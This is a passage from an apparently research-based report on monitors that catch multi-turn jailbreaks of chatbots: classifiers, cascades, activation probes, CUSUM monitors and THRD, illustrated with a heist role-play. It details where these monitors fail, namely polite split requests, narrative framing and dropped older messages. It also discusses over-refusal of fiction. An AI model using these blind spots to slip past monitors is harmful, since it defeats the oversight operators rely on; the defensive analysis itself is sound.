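Training used 4,000 conversations containing attacks, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. The researchers made versions of each attack conversation that ended at successive user messages, so that the model would learn to judge a dialogue before it was complete. A later stage of training penalized the model twice as much for scoring a conversation one point too low as for scoring it one point too high.

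Miah and colleagues then tried to obtain 120 kinds of harmful help, using seven multi-turn attack methods. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time against the unprotected model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding Llama Guard 3, adapted to read several turns, reduced this to 55.1%, and TRACE reduced it to 14.5%. With Llama Guard, the success rate ranged from 20.8% for one attack method to 94.2% for another, so the average is a poor guide to how well it would block a new one. TRACE's training conversations came from five of the seven methods. The other two succeeded about 20% of the time against TRACE, compared with 80.8% and 48.3% against the unprotected model.

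TRACE fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts, compared with 93.0% for the unprotected model, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. But these were single prompts, not long crime stories. In multi-turn tests, the model noted signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh, but in almost none of the harmless ones. A fairer test for fiction would use harmless conversations that also escalate, such as a crime story with a crew, a target and a plan.

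The results support training a chatbot to reason about the whole dialogue, but they don't isolate the effect of the earlier turns, since Miah and colleagues changed the model's training as well as its instructions. The review also delays each reply, because the model must write it first. It averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks.

### General-purpose models as judges

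An operator without a specialised classifier can ask a general-purpose model to judge the transcript. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes one such check, which developers can add to their applications from the company's guardrails library. The check sends the latest input and up to ten previous turns to a model the developer chooses. The model returns a confidence score and a written reason, and the check flags the conversation if the score reaches a threshold. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7 and raising the threshold if the check flags too many edgy but harmless prompts.

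This check looks for attempts to get around safety rules, not for harmful content. It should flag a user who tells the chatbot to play an AI with no restrictions, but not one who asks directly how to make a bomb. OpenAI leaves the direct request to a separate moderation check. Both checks might miss the heist, because Marta's user never tells the chatbot to ignore its rules or makes an openly criminal request.

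OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it caught practically every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, but half of the checks took at least three seconds. GPT-4.1-mini, the default, took about half as long but caught no attacks at the same false-positive rate. This can happen when a model gives its highest confidence score to many harmless conversations, leaving no threshold that separates them from the attacks.

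GPT-4.1's near-perfect result probably overstates how well it would do on real role-play. OpenAI made the harmless conversations by having GPT-4.1 expand each innocent prompt into a synthetic five-turn dialogue. These dialogues looked nothing like the attacks, and a judge could score well from that difference alone. OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison with the history removed, so the test doesn't show whether the ten previous turns helped.

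More specific instructions can help a general model detect more jailbreak attempts. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues asked 48 students to attack a small Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations. Just over half involved impersonation or a fictional scenario, the most common family of techniques. They then showed GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks without further guidance and 78.0% when also given a taxonomy, or structured list, of attack techniques. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had missed before but missed two it had previously caught.

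This test included no harmless conversations, so a judge that answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%. The taxonomy names role-play and fictional framing as attack techniques, and it might also have made GPT-5 more likely to flag ordinary stories. Giarrusso and colleagues also gave GPT-5 both sides of each conversation, except the chatbot's final reply, and asked it to name the techniques the attacker had used. It found 22% of them without the taxonomy and 26% with it, counting only the broadest categories. Because this was a different task, these figures can't show whether reading the chatbot's replies helped.

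A smaller model built for this purpose can outperform a general one. The detector from Hu and colleagues had an F1 score 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's and half the false-positive rate. It condenses each message into a summary, then compares the summaries to find patterns such as escalation or a return to a request the chatbot had refused. It can also look back at individual words. Replacing the comparison step with a simple average of the messages made detection significantly worse, which suggests that the relationships between messages carry information that is missing from the messages taken separately.

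Summaries also save computing power. In a standard language model, every token can interact with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Twenty-four messages of 256 tokens each make 6,144 tokens, or nearly 38 million pairs to compare in each layer. To limit this work, Hu and colleagues' detector reads only the 24 most recent messages, about 12 turns, and at most 256 tokens of each. If Marta's user named the real shop in the third turn and asked for the list in the twentieth, the detector would no longer have the message that named the shop.

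## Screening every conversation at low cost

A classifier that reads the whole dialogue is usually a second language model running beside the chatbot. It has to process everything the user and the chatbot write, and on most services nearly all of that is harmless. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), using a model as capable as the chatbot to monitor every interaction could double the cost. Anthropic's exchange classifier was far smaller than the chatbot it protected but would still have added roughly a third to the cost.

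In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to a more expensive one. An operator could also save money by dropping older messages, as Hu and colleagues did, but a cascade keeps the whole dialogue.

### A second look instead of a refusal

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small classifier reads every exchange. If it flags one, a larger classifier reads the same exchange, and only the larger one can stop the reply. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some extra computing power and perhaps delays the reply briefly, but it doesn't cause a refusal. This lets the operator set a low threshold for the first stage, which could flag even fictional burglaries as long as the second stage could tell them from real plans.

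Misses in the first stage are more serious, because those conversations never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful conversations and the second stage catches 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. At that setting, the first stage sent about 10% of live traffic to the second.

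Both stages of Anthropic's cascade evaluate the reply together with the conversation. If the first stage checked only the latest message, it would clear the request for Marta's list, and the request would never reach the larger classifier.

### The cost arithmetic

Let the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic be 1 unit. If the first stage costs *c* units and escalates a share *e* of the traffic, then

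total cost = *c* + *e*

The first-stage model was about one third the size and cost of the larger one, so the total cost was 0.33 units for the first stage plus 0.10 for escalated traffic, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. The cost would still be 0.33 units with no escalation, so a large further saving has to come from a cheaper first stage.

Anthropic's final system uses a linear probe there, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations instead of its text. The probe takes almost no compute to run and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

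The reported savings don't exactly match this arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues say the two-stage cascade cost 5.4 times less than their original exchange classifier, and that switching to the newer large classifier would alone have cut the cost threefold. Dividing 3 by 5.4 puts the cascade at about 0.56 units, not 0.43. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Escalated exchanges may also be longer than average, which would raise the cost of checking them a second time.

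A cascade saves less when more of the traffic looks suspicious. Few conversations touch on the weapons that Anthropic's classifiers look for, but a classifier for burglary and violence on a role-play service would probably escalate much more. If it escalated 40% of traffic, the cost would be 0.73 units with the small classifier in front, or 0.40 with a probe. With the small classifier, the cascade would save nothing once it escalated two thirds of traffic.

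### How a linear probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it reads or writes, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer uses. The chatbot has to compute these anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *z*ₜ is a raw score, or logit, which σ again turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

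The activations at each token also depend on the text before it, because the model uses earlier tokens to process each new one. When the chatbot writes the second step of Marta's list, its activations may carry information about the shop that the user named three turns earlier. The probe can use this context without reading the dialogue again, if the model represents it in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

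Cunningham and colleagues gave their probe the activations from every layer, joined into one list. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded when the probe used fewer layers. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one when the researchers set all three to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

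The probe also needs very little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the researchers calculate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

To use a probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations, which developers who rent a chatbot through another company's API usually don't have. Activation patterns also differ between models, so the operator must train a new probe for each one.

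### Training a probe to leave a harmless opening alone

A probe that scores every token separately will sometimes give a high score to a single harmless word. To reduce these false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues average the logit over the latest 16 tokens during training:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One alarming word in a heist scene then has little effect unless the words around it also score highly. In tests of other window sizes, both much shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

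The labels cause a harder problem because one label has to serve for every token, as in Sharma and colleagues' reply classifier. Suppose two dialogues share the first five turns of the heist. One ends with Marta's list for Saturday and is labeled "harmful", and the other ends with the robbery going wrong and is labeled "harmless". If training applied those labels equally at every token, the shared opening would be labeled harmful in one dialogue and harmless in the other. The probe would learn to give the opening about a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful.

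The researchers avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. With *y* as the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and ℓ as the usual penalty for a wrong probability, the loss for one exchange is

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax, and *τ* controls how strongly it favours the highest scores. The researchers set *τ* to 1. (The *τ* here has nothing to do with the alert threshold that Hu and colleagues write with the same letter.)

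In an example with only two tokens from the harmful version of the heist, one in the opening has a score of −4 and one in the list has a score of +4. The opening token's penalty is about 4, because the conversation is labelled harmful but the probe scores the token as harmless. Its weight is only about 0.0003, so it adds roughly 0.001 to the loss. With equal weights, it would have added about 2, and training would have pushed its score up. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless and still achieve a low loss by flagging the list.

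In the harmless version, a mistaken score of +4 anywhere would receive nearly all the weight and incur a penalty of about 4. A heavy training penalty makes sense because one confident flag is enough to interrupt a reply. In tests, averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

The loss still doesn't indicate which part of a harmful exchange is harmful, so the training data also needs hard negatives, such as harmless stories that name real shops.

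When the system is live, it replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average. Kramár and colleagues give the formula for one version of this:

*m*ₜ = *α* *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *m*ₜ₋₁

With *α* at 0.5, the latest token counts for half of the average, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. The software stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Mixing the two scores

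In Anthropic's final system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system calls a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

If the probe gives a heist scene a logit of +3 and the classifier gives it −5, the combined score is −0.6, on the harmless side. If the classifier gives it −3 instead, the combined score is +0.3, slightly on the harmful side. The final judgment therefore still depends partly on the probe, because the score that triggered the escalation has more than half the weight in the combined score.

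Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score and combined it with the classifier's because the two tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's and classifier's rankings agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and combining the scores let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The exact weights don't matter much, since weighting the two scores equally worked nearly as well in tests.

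### Flag rates on live traffic

Anthropic ran this system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe escalated about 550 and the full system flagged 5, or 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's escalations would therefore have ended without a refusal.

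The researchers compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 system. But the paper's comparison of four systems shows that most of that drop came before the cascade or the probe. Costs are relative to the first row.

| System | Chatbot protected | Relative cost | Queries refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
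| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a newer version of the 2025 design, which refused about a fifth as much traffic as the original. The cascade then sharply reduced compute without raising the refusal rate. Adding the probe reduced compute by a further factor of about eight, but the share of flagged queries rose by nearly 40%, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

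Some of that rise may be due to the probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests in testing than the text classifiers did. The different chatbot, period and mix of users could also explain some of it. In return, Anthropic got a system that costs less to run and in which hired testers found serious vulnerabilities less often than in the other three. If the original 2025 figure of 23.7% for added computing cost also applies to the first row, the final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the chatbot.

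### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage has an easier task. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, the system escalates the conversation to a "safety reasoner", a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. This second model determines which threat category, if any, a reply falls into and blocks replies in the high-risk categories. OpenAI still uses this design for its most capable released model, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

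A topic filter doesn't need to distinguish fiction from a real request. A hacker's monologue in a thriller and a plan for a real attack both concern cybersecurity, so the filter sends both to a more expensive model. A story's theme can be a good reason to examine it more closely, even though it is a poor reason to refuse it. However, the filter also escalates a lot of harmless work on the same subjects, so the expensive model has to process more text than it would if the filter looked for harm.

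OpenAI could extend this design to ordinary crimes such as burglary by adding them to the topics it screens for. For now, the two tiers cover only the two areas above, so Marta's list would never reach the safety reasoner, and ChatGPT's other safeguards would have to catch it.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Some of them help with the topic check. Others run during higher-risk uses and look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If one finds any, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, and then blocks the reply or lets it continue. A false alarm in this first stage makes the user wait, which is easier to put up with than a refusal but could still interrupt a long scene.

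OpenAI tested the two-tier system on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour.

| Recall on the test set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the reply. If so, checking both roughly halved the misses in biology but made almost no difference in cybersecurity, where the missed prompts and replies mostly belonged to the same cases. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the test sets differ and the table gives recall without a false-positive rate.

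Operators can also save money by monitoring more of the conversation only for some users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company has let its monitors use more context for accounts it considers higher risk, to catch cyber misuse they would otherwise miss. Monitors would presumably use less context for someone with a clean record who split a request over many messages.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

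Anthropic cut off its test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, perhaps 15,000 words, but a long role-play can exceed that. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on much longer inputs while developing safeguards for Google's Gemini models. They built the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted almost entirely of ordinary computer code, with a harmful request inserted into some of them. The researchers had trained most of the probes only on short prompts and short conversations.

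The simplest design averages the probe's scores over every token in the input, which hides a short harmful passage. Suppose 100 tokens out of 900,000 score +10 and all the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 if there were no harmful passage. In the tests, this probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

Taking the highest value of a moving average makes the harmful passage stand out, but each of the 900,000 tokens is also a chance for harmless text to cause a spike. This probe missed only 1.7% of the attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

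A third design, the attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token. The weights add up to 1 across the whole input, so hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. The researchers chose a variant that computes this weighted average within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to look for misuse in the same inputs.

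| Detector | Attacks missed, long prompts | Harmless flagged, long prompts | Attacks missed, multi-turn | Harmless flagged, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest window (chosen) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
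| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The chosen probe handles long prompts about as well as Flash does. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much.

The multi-turn results matter more for role-play than the long-prompt results, because each long prompt contains a complete harmful request in one place. The multi-turn attacks, which the researchers generated artificially, start out harmless or ambiguous and escalate over several turns. The harmless conversations develop in a similar way but never become malicious. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of the attacks, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, so it seems to have reacted to almost any developing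 discussion of security.

Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but it may not have the same fault. Kramár and colleagues trained their version with a plain average and added the moving average afterwards, without the softmax weighting that Cunningham and colleagues found so useful.

In another of the Gemini tests, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attack requests as narratives, and used another model to check that the answers would still be harmful. The chosen probe missed 42% of the narratives, compared with 9% of the plainly worded attacks. Flash missed 21% of the narratives. These were single prompts about cyberattacks, so the figures may not hold for a long heist story, but they suggest that a fictional frame can weaken a probe much more than length alone does.

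When setting the thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless request that resembles an attack. They consider it acceptable to flag such lookalikes occasionally. That may be reasonable for security questions, but much of the ordinary traffic on a role-play service would be lookalikes, so an operator that used these weights would often interrupt people writing crime fiction.

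Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with Flash in a cascade that uses two thresholds. The system passes inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything without a second check. When Flash examined 8% of the inputs, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and a version costing about one fiftieth as much as Flash still did better than Flash. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Flash can catch a disguised attack only if the probe scores it above the lower threshold.

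Google now uses misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The study's probes check only the model's input, and the researchers leave probing its replies to future work. In the heist, such a probe would check the request for Marta's list, but it wouldn't check the list itself until the user sent a seventh message and the list became part of the input.

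## Monitors that add up evidence over many turns

A classifier that scores each exchange separately can miss a role-play in which every turn is only slightly suspicious, because no single score crosses the threshold. A trajectory monitor carries its score forward from turn to turn, so several weak signals can together trigger an alarm.

### The CUSUM rule

The simplest monitor of this kind uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a rule from 1954 for a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the problem as a stream of observations that switches from one distribution to another at an unknown time. A monitor must detect the switch as soon as possible while rarely raising a false alarm. The paper is about finding the point where a chatbot starts making things up, but the same mathematics applies to a conversation that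 turns from fiction into planning.

The rule is

*G*(*i*) = max(0, *G*(*i* − 1) + *l*(*i*)), with *G*(0) = 0

Here *l*(*i*) is the evidence from turn *i*, which is positive if the turn looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless. *G*(*i*) is the running score. The monitor stops the chat at the first turn where *G*(*i*) reaches a threshold *h*. The table shows two invented conversations with *h* = 2.

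| Turn | First chat: increment | First chat: running score | Second chat: increment | Second chat: running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 (stop) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | | | −0.2 | 0 |

The first chat could be a shortened version of the heist, in which the user introduces Marta, names a real shop, names its alarm and asks for a plan for Saturday. No turn scores more than 1.1, but the last three add up to 2.2. The second could be a robbery at an invented bank that gets tense and then calms down. Its score never gets above 0.2.

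In the standard form of the rule, each increment is a log-likelihood ratio. A scorer gives turn *i* a score *s*(*i*), and the monitor compares how often such a score occurs in harmful and in harmless conversations:

*l*(*i*) = ln [*P*(*s*(*i*) | harmful) / *P*(*s*(*i*) | harmless)]

An increment of 0.7 means that the score is about twice as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones, and 1.1 means about three times. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the combined ratio for turns two to four of the first chat is about 9 (1.5 × 2 × 3). The threshold of 2 corresponds to a ratio of about 7.4. These ratios are not the odds that the user is a burglar, which also depend on how rare burglars are among people who role-play heists.

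The zero in the formula keeps the score from going negative, so a user can't build up credit with harmless turns. Without it, twenty harmless turns at −0.3 would bring the score to −6, and the same three suspicious turns would raise it only to −3.8. With it, the score is still 0 after the harmless turns, and the three suspicious turns set off the alarm as before.

### When adding up scores works

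For a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting the change. This guarantee holds only if the average increment per turn is negative while the conversation is harmless and positive once it becomes harmful.

The size of the average increment also matters. With a threshold of 2, an average of 0.5 per harmful turn triggers an alarm after about four such turns. An average of 0.05 takes about forty, and by then the user would have had the list for a long time. If harmless conversations average slightly above zero, the total will eventually cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. At +0.02 per turn this takes about a hundred turns, which a long-running story could easily reach.

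*SafeDream* (2026) describes a jailbreak monitor that deals with this by subtracting a baseline. The monitor converts each turn's risk score *r*, between 0 and 1, to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations. An ordinary chat then adds roughly zero per turn on average, while an attack that stays above the baseline keeps raising the total. An average of exactly zero isn't quite enough, because random variation can still carry the total over any threshold if the chat goes on long enough. An operator could fix this by setting κ slightly above the harmless average.

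How well the monitor handles fiction depends heavily on which harmless conversations go into the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary chats have a risk score of 0.1, which makes κ about −2.2. A crime novel with a steady score of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.4, so every turn adds about 0.8. With a threshold of 5, the monitor would raise an alarm at the seventh turn, even though the story never got darker. The operator could compute the baseline from crime fiction instead, but then a real plan inside a story would also add less evidence per turn.

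SafeDream's monitor also has a "gray zone" just below the alarm threshold, where it runs a further analysis before deciding. This resembles the second stage of a cascade, except that the trigger is the accumulated score rather than any single exchange.

### An audit of the condition

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested whether the condition holds for jailbreaks in ordinary language. They audited six defences on six open-weight models, producing 13,800 test records. The attacks included role-play, assigned personas and requests split over several turns. Five of the defences handle one prompt at a time, while the sixth follows the conversation. The researchers ran the sixth with a CUSUM rule on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which the user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

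The jailbreak succeeded in 2,526 of these conversations. The monitor flagged 306 of them, a recall of 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1%, so it was slightly more likely to flag a failed attack than a successful one. The results for individual models show the same mismatch.

| Model | Conversations that the monitor flagged | Conversations that ended in a jailbreak |
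|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 17.9% | 34.9% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 17.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 12.7% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 7.3% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.6% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek complied more than three times as often as Gemma but triggered fewer than half as many alarms. DeepSeek, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo had each refused all 100 of the audit's single-message attacks, so a model's refusals on single prompts did not predict how it would handle a request split across several messages.

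Pratap and colleagues say the attacks were missed because the individual turns are polite. The rule for adding up scores works as designed, but each turn scores about the same as a harmless message, so the increments stay near zero and the total keeps falling back.

The audit is strong evidence against this combination of rule and scores, but weaker evidence against such monitors in general. The monitor's developers said it should check the conversation after every turn and either stop it or let it continue, but they did not specify how to combine the evidence. Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM for its guarantee. The developers had reported a 93% success rate on a different set of split-up requests. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual parts of those requests were more suspicious.

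The paper is also somewhat unclear about how much of the conversation the scorer received. It describes the monitor as inspecting the whole conversation so far, but the increments as coming from a scorer of single turns. If the scorer judged each turn alone, the low recall isn't surprising, since in the sixth message Marta's user seems to be asking for an edit. Half of the conversations were scored by a keyword scorer and half by a language model, and a keyword scorer would find little in a polite request. The published figures pool the two, so the language model may have done much better than 12%. The researchers consider separate figures for each scorer the most important follow-up.

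The "clean" conversations behind the 15.1% were apparently failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so the figure isn't a false-positive rate in the usual sense either. An operator might well want to know about a failed attack. If every conversation is counted as an attempt, the monitor flagged 829 of 6,000, or 13.8%. The audit doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt someone writing a novel.

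The attack prompts came mostly from public collections, and nobody had adjusted them to keep the monitor's scores low. Someone who knew about the monitor could presumably evade it at least as well, so for this set-up the 12.11% is more likely too high than too low.

### Learning the pattern instead of summing scores

One way around the problem is to score the conversation as a whole instead of each turn separately. Microsoft was doing this by April 2024, when it published *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*. Its researchers had found an attack they named Crescendo, in which each request builds on the chatbot's last answer and asks for only a little more. Microsoft's filters couldn't detect the attack from single prompts, so the company adapted them to examine the whole prior conversation. It reports that this longer context made the attack significantly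 less effective, even without improvements to the detectors themselves, but it gives no figures. Kuo and colleagues later found that most existing guard models helped only slightly when they read whole dialogues, so the benefit probably depends on the detector.

A designer can also keep the running sum and learn the increments from data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* cites a proof by Gong and colleagues that a neural network trained to tell the two kinds of data apart recovers, in the ideal case, the log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM needs. But a sum can't represent every pattern. For example, if a user returns in turn nine to something the chatbot refused in turn four, it is the relationship between the two turns that is suspicious.

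The detector from Hu and colleagues learns such relationships by comparing summaries of the messages. They trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. Half of the jailbreaks disguised the request as something respectable, such as journalism, scholarship or fiction. The harmless conversations included hard negatives that, like many attacks, run long, grow steadily more complex or contain polite follow-up questions.

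The detector's F1 score was 0.939 on the 14,038 test conversations. The table compares it with general-purpose models and with versions of itself with parts removed.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without looking back at individual words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Without comparing the summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Simple average of the messages | 75.6% | 4.6% |
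| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, given the last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The first four rows are the most useful because those versions all start from the same language encoder. Comparing the summaries accounts for most of the gain in recall. Looking back at individual words mainly reduces false alarms, apparently because many harmless conversations, such as step-by-step lessons, also escalate. A detector for crime fiction would probably need both, since a heist story follows the same overall pattern as an attack.

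The comparison with the Claude models is less even. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations from the test set, but their detector had still been trained on the same broad types of attack that the test set contains, and a general-purpose model had no such training.

Two features of the test make it less informative for an operator who wants to intervene during a chat. The scores are for complete conversations, so they don't show how early the detector would have raised an alert. The detector also drops the chatbot's final reply before classifying the conversation, so in the heist its input would include the request for Marta's list but not the list.

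### Combining the prompt, the history and the reply

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, take a different approach that requires no training. Their system asks a language model for three judgments and combines them in a formula. The model rates the risk of the current prompt, *R*, from 1 to 5. It judges whether the conversation as a whole is safe or unsafe. In many cases it also judges, after the chatbot has replied, whether the reply may help someone cause harm. The risk score for the turn is

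*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(*αH*² + *βA*²)

*H* stands for the history and *A* for the chatbot's answer. Each equals a constant *γ* if the corresponding judgment at the previous turn was bad, and 0 otherwise. *α* and *β* are their weights. The factor in the middle shrinks as *R* rises, so past turns count fully when the prompt looks innocent and not at all when *R* is 5. A prompt with that score is enough on its own to justify refusal. The system answers normally if *F* is 2 or less, answers cautiously up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

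Suppose *α* and *β* are 0.5 and *γ* is 2 (these values are invented). The request for Marta's list looks mild, so *R* might be 2. With no warnings from earlier turns, *F* is also 2 and the user gets a normal answer. If both the history and the last reply looked bad, *F* is 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5, slightly too low to trigger a refusal.

The system adds a penalty when the score has been rising over three turns, which would lead it to refuse that request. But under the current formula, an unchanged score also counts as rising, so a crime story that stayed at 2 for three turns would get the penalty and no longer receive normal answers.

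THRD keeps track of the conversation mostly through its second judgment, for which the model rereads the history at every turn. It doesn't add up old scores as CUSUM does. The check on the reply affects only the next turn, so if the prompt and history checks let the sixth message through, the user would get Marta's list, and the reply check would raise suspicion only at the seventh.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open-weight models against two automated multi-turn attacks. The attacks succeeded 73 to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.2 to 4.0% of the time with THRD. The researchers also removed each part of THRD in turn and tested what remained against one of the attacks on Llama-3-8B.

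| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Full THRD | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the reply judgment | 17.1% |
| Without the prompt score | 25.4% |
| Without the history judgment | 26.1% |
| Without the history and reply judgments | 33.3% |

All three judgments clearly help against this attack, in which several models plan the conversation together. The other attack was easier to stop. Two defences designed for single prompts, applied to each turn separately, held its success rate to 2.4 to 6.7%, about as well as THRD did. Against the planned attack, the same two defences let through 17.5 to 86.2%. How much a monitor gains from the conversation history therefore depends heavily on how the attack unfolds.

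The evidence that the order of the turns matters is weaker. When the researchers shuffled the history before the model judged it, the success rate of the easier attack rose from 0.7 to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8 to 1.2% on the other. They say this confirms that THRD uses the order, but the change is only about half a percentage point, and the shuffled version still stopped nearly every attempt. Most of the useful information seems to be in the content of the earlier turns.

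Harmful intent also showed early in these attacks. In the planned attack, THRD first refused by the second turn in 74% of cases on one model and 91% on the other. The heist takes six turns, and the first two are about its characters. Ma and colleagues expect attacks that spread their intent over longer conversations to be harder to detect.

"Permanent refusal" in the table means that once THRD has refused one turn, it refuses every later turn in that conversation. This stops an attacker from rephrasing until something works, but a novelist who set off one false alarm couldn't continue the story in that conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too cautious for general-purpose chatbots. Their test of needless refusals uses single harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a false alarm would cut off a longer conversation. Refusals of these prompts rose by 2.8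 percentage points on each model, mostly because the prompt score reacted to words such as "kill" in technical questions.

THRD is also slow. Its three judgments took about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other on a single graphics card, and most of that time was spent rereading the history. CUSUM itself requires only one addition and one comparison, although producing the scores it adds up also takes computation.

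### Conversation length as a false clue

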